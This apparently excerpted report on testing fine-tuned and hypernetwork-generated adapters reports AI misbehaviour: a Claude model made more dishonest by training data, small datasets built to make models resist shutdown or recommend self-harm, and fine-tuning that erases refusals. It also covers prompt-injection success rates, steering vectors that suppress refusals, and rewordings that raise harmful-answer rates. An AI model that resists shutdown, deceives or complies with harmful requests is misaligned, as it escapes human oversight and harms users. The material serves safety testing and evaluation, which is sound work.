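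The models still contained the information that a request was harmful. A few safety examples restored refusals, and starting the answer with refusal-style words halved the rate of harmful answers without any training. Fine-tuning seems to have disrupted the last steps between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, much as skipping layers did in FlexiDepth. LoRA adapters caused less early damage than full fine-tuning, but protected less well as the dataset grew.

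The effect isn't always so large. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on harmless instructions, its rate of unsafe answers rose only from 40.75% to 44.85%. The model already gave many unsafe answers to their attack prompts, so fine-tuning had less safe behaviour to remove.

Adapters from strangers can be riskier. Arazzi and colleagues trained adapters for professional fields such as medicine and law on seven base models, and the resulting models gave harmful answers to 69.8% of harmful requests. With safety examples mixed into the training data, the figure was 1.4%. The base models had never learned to refuse, so the adapters trained without safety examples failed to add safety rather than removing it. Someone who downloads such an adapter has no sign of whether it was trained with safety examples.

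#### A side effect in a commercial model

Large developers have also failed to foresee the effects of their training data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that data meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest. Anthropic left that part of the training out of the next version, Opus 4.8, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*.

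The same part of the training had also covered robustness to hostile agents, so removing it may have had a cost. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports better honesty but weaker resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. In tests where the model operated a computer, a single attempt succeeded 7.14% of the time, up from 0.46% for Opus 4.7 (both with reasoning on and without extra safeguards). In *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the omitted training the likely cause. That is plausible, but the two versions may differ in other ways, and Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessor in a test of web browsing. (The attackers had developed those browsing attacks against Opus 4.7, which makes the comparison unfair to it.)

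In this case, Anthropic had one model to investigate and one training mixture to correct. It still found the problem late and could correct it only in a new model.

### Predicting side effects before training

If developers could predict side effects from a dataset, they could avoid some of these surprises. Ye and colleagues tested how well people and models can predict them. They first built 6,575 small datasets, most of about 150 examples, that look fairly ordinary but cause one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. One consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model fine-tuned on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

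They then showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers and to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and asked which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. Many datasets cause several behaviours, so there are two ways to score the answers.

| Who predicted | Named any behaviour the dataset causes | Named the behaviour it was built to cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
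| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The researchers did only slightly better than chance, but they spent a median of just 2.6 minutes on each dataset. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better, scoring 86%, but partly by answering "resisting shutdown", a behaviour that two-thirds of the datasets cause. Ye and colleagues also built the datasets to be surprising, so predictions about ordinary data might be more accurate.

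Most of the side effects seem to come from the data rather than from the particular model. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets using a model with 1.7 billion weights, and 72% of the datasets caused the same behaviour in all five other models they tried. However, some side effects disappeared when they fine-tuned the same model on the same data again. A saved static adapter therefore reproduces an error more reliably than repeating the training does.

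Wang and colleagues' method adds a dataset's average activations to the untrained model and takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. It predicted the preferences for pandas (25.8%, against an actual 30.0%) and the United Kingdom (13.0%, against 11.2%) fairly well, but it failed on Ronald Reagan and New York City. The table shows its safety predictions, in per cent, for a model that began with 40.75% unsafe answers.

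| Fine-tuning data | Predicted unsafe answers | Actual unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that include safety topics | 47.25 | 41.85 |
| Instructions without safety topics | 52.10 | 44.85 |
| Secure code | 45.05 | 47.85 |
| Insecure code | 44.85 | 45.40 |

The method correctly predicted an increase for all four datasets. But it rated the two code datasets as the least harmful when they were the most harmful, so a developer who used it to choose the safest dataset would have picked one of the worst.

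Some tools for predicting the results of fine-tuning aren't designed to assess safety. *TuneAhead* (2026) uses dataset statistics and a short trial run to estimate how well a fine-tuned model will perform, and its impact statement warns against using it as a safety filter.

Side effects would be harder to predict for a generator, because they could depend on the conditioning input. With eight possible behaviours and 100 kinds of document, there are 800 predictions to make instead of eight.

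#### Inspecting the weights instead

A developer could also examine an adapter without running the model. This would suit generated adapters, since an automatic check could inspect each new one. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained 38 adapters for a small Llama model, some normally and others to prefer harmful or unhelpful answers. A classifier that used only the size, shape and direction of the weight changes separated the normal adapters from the others without a mistake, though the test set had only 11 adapters. Its scores also correlated at 0.72 with how often the adapted models complied with harmful requests.

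The classifier failed on adapters made in a different way. Paul built some by inserting steering vectors directly into the matrices, and a classifier trained on the other altered adapters rated every one of these healthier than any of those others. This is an extreme test, because models with these adapters no longer wrote coherent text. But *Latent Merger* found that generated adapters also differ in shape from directly trained ones, so a check of this kind would need recalibrating for each generator.

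### Does the use of a hypernetwork matter in itself?

A generator might change a model's behaviour simply because one network produces all the weights, whatever the input. Trojan and Gebala (2026), in *HypeLoRA*, tested something close to this in March 2026. They were interested in calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 80 of them right, it is overconfident by 0.10. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into M groups by confidence, here ten, and averages the gaps:

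ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in group m and N is the total.

Trojan and Gebala expected a shared hypernetwork to discourage overconfidence, because it has to coordinate the changes to all layers. They compared ordinary LoRA with two types of hypernetwork, a simple network (MLP) and a small transformer, on the text classifier RoBERTa. Each hypernetwork produced either both LoRA matrices or only B, with A fixed at random values. The table gives averages over three runs on two tasks, judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and whether film reviews are positive (SST-2). The CoLA score is the correlation between predicted and correct labels, multiplied by 100.

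| Method | CoLA score | CoLA ECE | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 63.94 | 0.120 | 94.99 | 0.046 |
| MLP, both matrices generated | 63.54 | 0.116 | 94.84 | 0.037 |
| Transformer, both matrices generated | 64.42 | 0.119 | 94.78 | 0.040 |
| MLP, A fixed | 48.25 | 0.130 | 92.89 | 0.047 |
| Transformer, A fixed | 60.69 | 0.100 | 94.56 | 0.028 |

Fully generated adapters did not systematically improve calibration over LoRA. Their calibration errors were slightly lower on SST-2, but on CoLA the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Fixing A gave the best calibration with the transformer but reduced accuracy somewhat. It didn't improve calibration with the MLP. Trojan and Gebala suspect that fixing A helps because it leaves the adapter less freedom to become overconfident.

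The hypernetwork in this experiment takes a learned label for each matrix, not the user's input, so it always produces the same adapter once training ends. Because this is another static change, the experiment can't show whether calibration varies between conditioning inputs. It does give some reason to think that a hypernetwork isn't a hazard in itself, and that any additional risk comes from letting the change depend on the input.

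### Advantages of generated changes

Dependence on the input also has advantages for safety, because a generated change can be confined to the inputs that need it. In the dialect example, a generator trained on good data shortens answers only for people who ask for shorter ones, which no constant change can do. Compliance2LoRA can apply stricter policies to a child's account without making the model more cautious for adults.

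An operator can also discard a generated change after one use, so a bad adapter made from one person's document needn't affect anyone else. Static LoRA adapters are just as easy to remove, but a service normally leaves them in place for everyone. But discarding adapters removes evidence, so an operator who wants to investigate complaints has to keep the conditioning inputs.

Finally, developers can repair a generator once and then use it to replace every adapter it has made. Static adapters on a public hub come from thousands of publishers, each of whom would have to retrain their own. Arazzi and colleagues avoided this retraining with a network that is itself a kind of generator. They trained it on pairs of adapters, one made without safety data and one with it, to convert the first into the second. The network cut harmful answers from about 70% to 13% and kept about 88% of the adapters'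 specialist knowledge. It also worked on 12 of 14 adapters downloaded from a public hub, though each base model needs its own version of the network.

They also found that each field needed its own correction. The change that made a medical adapter safe had little in common with the one for a legal adapter. A single fixed correction could not have repaired all the adapters, so a change that depends on its input was the safer choice in this case.

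Retraining a generator to repair some of its adapters can also alter those that worked well, a risk that repairing a single static adapter doesn't carry. If a million users have personal adapters, a fix for a few hundred dialect speakers can change the model for everyone else, and earlier test results no longer apply to any of their models.

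## Testing across the range of inputs before deployment

A developer can test a static fine-tune on a sample of queries, but a generator must be tested on pairs, each with a conditioning input c and a query q. How these are paired matters as much as the inputs and queries themselves. People who upload a contract mostly ask about that contract, but sometimes they ask about something unrelated, such as the weather. Writing every test query from the document leaves out the unrelated queries, while sampling documents and queries independently produces almost only mismatched pairs, so neither method gives an estimate of how often the service will fail its users.

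### Average, worst-group and tail risk

Let r(c, q) be the probability that the model with weights θ + H(c) gives a failing answer to q. A failure can be a wrong fact, a harmful answer or an unnecessary refusal, and each kind has its own r. If the tester draws pairs as they would occur in use, there are three useful measures:

- Average risk: E[ r(c, q) ], the share of all answers that fail.
- Worst-group risk: max over g of E[ r(c, q) | (c, q) ∈ g ], the same average for whichever group g of pairs does worst.
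- Tail risk: P( r(c, q) > τ ), the share of pairs whose probability of failure exceeds a threshold τ.

A group might be documents in Welsh, questions unrelated to the document, or users who write in dialect. The invented figures below show how two generators can have the same average risk but fail in very different ways.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk for the common 99% of pairs | 0.6% | 0.1% |
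| Risk for a rare 1% of pairs | 0.6% | 50% |
| Average risk | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Worst-group risk | 0.6% | 50% |
| Share of pairs with a risk above 10% | 0% | 1% |

Both generators fail about 6,000 times in a million requests. A's failures are scattered, so a user who asks again will probably get a good answer. About 5,000 of B's failures are concentrated in just 10,000 requests, and a user who repeats one of those requests will get another bad answer about half the time.

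Worst-group risk reveals this only if someone thought to define the relevant group. Tail risk does not require a list of groups, but the tester has to estimate r for individual pairs by asking the same question many times.

Nobody knows exactly how often people will ask unrelated questions before launch, so it is better to measure the risk for related and unrelated questions separately and combine the results later. If 1% of related questions and 10% of unrelated ones fail, the average risk is 1.45% when one question in twenty is unrelated and 2.8% when one in five is. The developer can update the average from usage figures without repeating any tests.

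### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the run leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate of unintended behaviour is below 3/300, or 1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

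Suppose a tester generates an adapter from each of 200 documents, asks each adapter 50 questions, and finds that all 10,000 answers are fine. If a faulty adapter gets every question wrong, asking it 50 questions reveals no more than asking it one, so the tester has really run only 200 trials. The rule of three then gives a bound of 3/200, which means up to 1.5% of adapters could be faulty. In a service with a million personal adapters, that would affect up to 15,000 people. Treating the 10,000 answers as independent would wrongly give a bound of 0.03%.

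Many faults probably affect only some queries. The table gives the upper bound on the share of faulty adapters after 10,000 clean answers, for three ways of dividing up those answers.

| Documents and queries | Faulty adapters fail on every query | Faulty adapters fail on one query in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 200 documents, 50 queries each | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2,000 documents, 5 queries each | 0.15% | 0.37% |
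| 10,000 documents, 1 query each | 0.03% | 0.30% |

Using more documents lowers the bound in both cases, and it takes little time when a generator makes an adapter in a fraction of a second. The tester should still run many queries on some adapters, because with one query per adapter, ten failures could come from ten ruined adapters or from a slight weakness in all the adapters tested.

Some published results come from fewer adapters than the number of test questions suggests. When Charakorn and colleagues replaced every SQuAD passage with the same sentence about a useful assistant, the model used a single adapter for all the questions. Compliance2LoRA's safety rate with all eight policies enabled also comes from one adapter, because the policies were the same for every request.

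The bound also holds only for the kinds of input in the sample. If 1% of documents are of some rare kind, a random sample of 200 will include about two of them on average, and there is a 13% chance that it includes none. A developer who wants to test the model on rare documents therefore has to search for them specifically.

### A test plan

Testing across the full distribution starts with a list of the kinds of conditioning input people might supply, including some they shouldn't. The examples here are for a shop that turns its documents into adapters for a help service.

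| Conditioning input | Example | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | The current refund policy | Wrong or missing facts |
| Unrelated | A chapter of a novel | Lost accuracy on ordinary questions |
| Empty | No text at all | Any difference from the base model |
| Contradictory | A policy that reverses a rule the base model has learned | Old facts in the answers |
| Very long | A manual of several hundred pages | Facts that depend on distant passages |
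| Unfamiliar | A list of part numbers, or a chat log in Welsh | Fluent nonsense |

After the generator reads each text, the tester asks questions about the text, questions about other things, and questions that test safety. The safety questions should include harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The tester then repeats the process for different groups of users. Differences between groups appear in the wording of the query and, if the generator reads people's messages rather than only documents, in the conditioning input as well.

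Five kinds of text (leaving out the empty one) and four groups of users make 20 combinations. With 300 texts for each, the tester needs 6,000 adapters, which Doc-to-LoRA could generate in about 20 minutes. Each clean combination then has a bound of 1%. To be 95% confident in all 20 bounds at once, the tester should use about 6/n instead of 3/n, which doubles the number of texts needed to keep the bound at 1%. Writing and grading the answers will take much longer than generating the adapters, so grading limits most tests.

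Testers should compare each result with the unmodified base model's responses, both with and without the same text in its prompt. Suppose the modified model answers a harmful request after the generator has processed a novel. If the base model refuses both with and without the novel in its prompt, the generator caused the failure. If it complies when the novel is in the prompt, the text itself weakens refusals, and the generator may have learned that effect from its teacher.

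The second comparison can be unreliable for very long texts. Doc-to-LoRA's base model can process only about 8,000 tokens, so an adapter that outperforms it on a 30,000-token document may still perform poorly. A tester could use a model with a longer context window as the reference, but differences between the two models would then affect the result.

### How much of the plan developers have covered

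Published experiments cover every row of the plan at least roughly, but they are spread over many systems.

| Kind of test | Systems tested |
|---|---|
| Matched text and related queries | All the adapter generators |
| Unrelated text | Doc-to-LoRA, SHINE, CLIK |
| Nearly empty text | Doc-to-LoRA |
| Contradictory text | Doc-to-LoRA, SHINE, CLIK |
| Very long text | Doc-to-LoRA |
| Unfamiliar input | Doc-to-LoRA, Profile-to-PEFT, Where to Steer (with changed prompts) |
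| Safety queries | Compliance2LoRA |
| Groups of users | HyperLoRA, the speech-recognition adapters |

Researchers have tested Doc-to-LoRA most thoroughly, but none of the studies described so far sent harmful requests to its adapters or compared groups of users. None of them combined the rows either, for example by sending harmful requests after a contradictory document.

The choice of measure can also make a result look better than it is. In the test of Doc-to-LoRA with the question and the document swapped, the model's answers contained 58.7% of the words in the reference answers, which Charakorn and colleagues call encouraging. But only 4.4% of the words the model wrote were in the reference answers, compared with 72.0% in the usual arrangement. SQuAD's answers are phrases from the passage, so a model that ignored the question and repeated the passage would also score well on the first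 measure.

Choosing a baseline by its average performance can also distort a comparison. Gadgil and colleagues chose their fixed layer by its average steerability, but also reported the share of inputs that could be steered. A fixed layer chosen to minimise anti-steerable inputs might have performed closer to their method. They also steered towards only one behaviour at a time, and they don't assume the results carry over to several at once.

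### Rare answers to the same question

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so one pair of conditioning input and query can produce both good and bad answers. Most safety tests sample one answer per request. In April 2026, Angell, Singhal and colleagues showed how much such tests can miss in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent five models 313 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, taking the most predictable answer to each request and then sampling 10,000 answers. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

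| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These models are small and much less capable than current ones, but the same arithmetic applies to any model. If a model receives a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, it will give about one harmful answer a day.

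Another model judged the answers, and with so many samples even rare mistakes add up. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to about 63% of requests. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors could affect their estimates.

#### Estimating a small probability

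Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is too expensive for routine use. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events:

1. Add a steering vector to the model's activations to make refusals less likely. This gives an unsafe version of the model.
2. Bring that version closer to the original, by blending the two models' predictions or by letting the original take over after the first few tokens.
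3. Sample k answers from the unsafe version, and have the judge mark each one as harmful (h = 1) or not (h = 0).
4. Weight each harmful answer by how probable it is under the original model, p, relative to the unsafe version, u.

The estimated risk is

(1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ) / u(yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the i-th answer. As a simplified example, suppose that harmful answers are 1,000 times as probable under the unsafe version, and that 50 of 500 samples are harmful. Each of the 50 then counts as 1/1,000, and the estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 answers to produce even one harmful example.

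The method gives the right value on average for any unsafe version that can produce all the answers the original can. But a poor choice of unsafe version makes individual estimates unreliable, because a few answers with very large weights can dominate the sum. Angell and colleagues therefore search for the best settings on a tenth of the requests. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for estimating how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts.

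#### The effect of rewording

Angell and colleagues used a method of estimating risk that takes little compute to test how much the wording of a request matters. They had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models being tested. The estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. It rose from about one in eight million to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from one in 5,000 to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B.

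The lowest of these figures are hard to verify, since 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to distinguish one in a million from one in eight million. Taking the worst of 25 estimates also tends to select ones that are too high by chance. But a few dozen samples are enough to check a risk of 19%, and ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. A developer who tests only one wording of each request can therefore misjudge the risk by a factor of thousands.

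With a generator, users can also reword the conditioning input, as in Text-to-LoRA's sheep-counting example. A test for tail risk would have to reword both this input and the prompt, and none of the generator studies described so far has done this with harmful requests.

#### Predicting the worst case

Estimates for individual pairs also allow a forecast. If developers know what share of pairs has a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n future pairs exceeds τ is

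1 − P( r ≤ τ )ⁿ

If one pair in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, the next 1,000 pairs have a 63% chance of including at least one that does, and the next 10,000 are almost certain to include one.

Angell and colleagues divided their 7,725 rewordings at random and used 30% of them to predict the worst risk in the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the random division made the task easier than it would be in practice. Most requests would have had rewordings in both parts, so most of the queries in the second part were new versions of requests in the first. This is the same mistake as counting 50 questions to one adapter as 50 trials. A stricter check would have kept all the rewordings of a request in the same part.

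The method should carry over to generated adapters, because a developer who has the weights can calculate p(yᵢ) with an adapter in place. It might need a new unsafe version for each adapter, which would take more computation. Even if it didn't, sampling 500 answers to one query with each of 6,000 adapters would mean generating three million answers. A developer might reserve the method for combinations that passed every ordinary test and would do the most harm if they failed. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions and models that don't reason before answering, though they describe how to extend the method to conversations and reasoning models.

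### When no test can cover everything

A finite test can't cover an open set of inputs. Each bound holds only if future inputs resemble those in the test, but users will supply documents that the testers didn't anticipate, and attackers will choose theirs to cause trouble. The same limit applies to a static model's queries, but the gap is larger for a generator because both its documents and the queries are open-ended. The best response is to limit the damage that an untested adapter can do and to detect any that occurs.

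#### Limiting the size of a change

Small changes to the weights are usually less dangerous than large ones, so an operator could cap them. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, turn this idea into a guarantee. They compute a region T around the current weights such that

E[ φ(θ′, x, y) ] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

where x and y are an input and its correct answer, φ measures the model's error and δ is the highest acceptable average. If an update would move the weights outside T, the system moves them to the nearest point inside it. In the simplest case, T is a box that gives every weight its own permitted range. The guarantee holds whatever data or algorithm produced the update, so in principle it would cover a generator that nobody had tested.

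It would not fit generated adapters perfectly. Clipping individual entries of BA to the box usually produces a matrix that no longer factors into two thin ones and so needs far more storage. Scaling down the whole adapter until it fits avoids this, but would make Doc-to-LoRA's adapters even worse at overriding well-established facts.

The guarantee also concerns average error, so it could hold while the model does badly for a rare group. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate the average from a finite sample, so they add a statistical bound on the chance that the guarantee is wrong. They handle a series of tasks by computing a region for each and staying where all the regions overlap. A developer could do the same for groups of users, but the region would be smaller.

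The experiments used image classifiers, a hate-speech classifier and adaptation to several languages, with ordinary training updates. Limiting the size of activation changes would be simpler, and a low enough limit would have prevented most of the harm from the steering vectors made from insecure code.

#### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and falling back

A system could also compare each conditioning input with the generator's training data, for instance by embedding distance, and decline to generate an adapter when it finds nothing similar. The generator studies described so far offer only indirect evidence that this would work. Profile-to-PEFT did worse for unusual users, but so did its base model, and HyperLoRA's coverage measure predicted scores poorly.

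Even a good detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of unfamiliar documents and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, and one document in 100 is unfamiliar. Out of 10,000 documents, it flags 90 unfamiliar ones and 495 ordinary ones. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the system does with flagged documents. If it falls back to the base model with the document in its prompt, a false alarm takes some extra time and memory, but the user still gets a good answer. If the document is too long for the prompt, the system may have to refuse it.

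Researchers have tested one fallback on generated adapters, the word-overlap gate for Doc-to-LoRA, which helps only when the question is unrelated to the document.

An operator can also run a fixed set of queries on each adapter when the generator creates it. If an adapter passes 50 safety queries, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 6% on its failure rate for queries of this kind. This bound is weak, but the test would catch an adapter that had lost most of its refusals. The extra seconds are worthwhile for an adapter made from a contract that people will consult for months, but much less so for MoEGen, which computes a new adapter for every prompt.

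#### Logging and monitoring

After launch, the number of adapters an operator can check keeps growing. If one adapter in 1,000 has a fault that a check would reveal, and the operator checks 1,000 new adapters a day, the chance of finding at least one faulty adapter is 63% on the first day and 99.9% within a week. Monitoring can shorten a problem but can't prevent it, because other users will already have received faulty adapters by the time the operator finds one.

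The operator's records should include the conditioning input, the generator's version, and any gate or limit that acted on the adapter. Screening the text that updates a model can also help, although it failed to stop the first harmful updates in the conversations that researchers tried. None of the generator studies described so far tested logging or monitoring in a working service.

### What the rules require

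Regulators usually approve a product in a particular state and then have to decide which later changes need new approval. A generator makes this hard because its purpose is to produce changes after approval.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider must first complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against those requirements. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains what happens if the system changes later. A "substantial modification" makes it a new system in law, and it needs a new assessment. The change has to meet two conditions:

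- The initial assessment did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and described them in the technical documentation. Schnurr notes that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

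As of December 2026, these high-risk requirements do not yet apply. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the Act as in force, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the main dates. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. They will apply to a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

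It is unsettled how these rules apply to generated changes. Suppose a recruitment service generates an adapter from each employer's job description. There are at least three ways to read the law:

1. The base model and generator never change, so an adapter is part of the system's normal operation and modifies nothing.
2. Each adapter is a change to the system, but the provider planned for it in the initial assessment, so it isn't substantial.
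3. An adapter that takes the system outside the assessed limits, for example by making it less accurate for older applicants, is a substantial modification.

The first two readings are compatible with ordinary use, and the third shows why the first is incomplete. The provision on continued learning fits test-time learning better than it fits a generator, which stops learning when its training ends, so it doesn't obviously help here. Retraining the generator is a more conventional change, and Schnurr gives retraining that shifts accuracy between groups as an example of a change that could affect compliance.

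In one of Schnurr's borderline cases, which is very similar to the recruitment service, an employer adjusts the scoring weights of a hiring system through settings that the vendor provides. No code or training data changes, but the risks might, and Schnurr thinks official guidance should clarify whether this counts as a substantial modification. The answer also determines who is responsible, because anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the legal duties of its provider. On a strict reading, an employer could become a provider by uploading a job description. That would be odd, which is a good argument for treating adapters within the assessed range as normal operation.

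The provider can reduce the uncertainty by describing a wide range of conditioning inputs in the initial assessment. It then needs evidence that the system meets the requirements across that range, and testing only on matched documents can't provide it.

The European Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026, but they cover only which systems are high-risk, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). In June, Schnurr listed guidelines on substantial modification among those still in preparation.

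The July regulation also makes it easier to test for bias. Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The European Union has now extended this permission to the organisations that deploy such systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The permission applies only in exceptional cases where the processing is strictly necessary.

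#### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure, though only for medical devices. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

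1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with criteria that each must meet.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA's current guidance, from August 2025, keeps this structure and is not binding. It also explains when a modification still needs a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

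Two passages in the 2024 version come close to describing a generator. The FDA will consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, and it suggests that manufacturers limit the range of these updates. A plan can also include local changes, which differ between hospitals or even individual patients, if the manufacturer states what conditions call for them. Generating an adapter from each patient's records would be both an automatic change and a local one.

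But the FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific modifications, each linked to a performance test. A manufacturer can't list a million future adapters, but it could describe them as one type of modification, with a fixed rank, a maximum size, a defined kind of patient record and a test that every adapter must pass before use. It is unclear whether the FDA would accept this as specific enough, or whether it would regard an adapter as a modification at all. If it does regard adapters as modifications, and the manufacturer departs from the authorised plan, the device will probably need a new submission.
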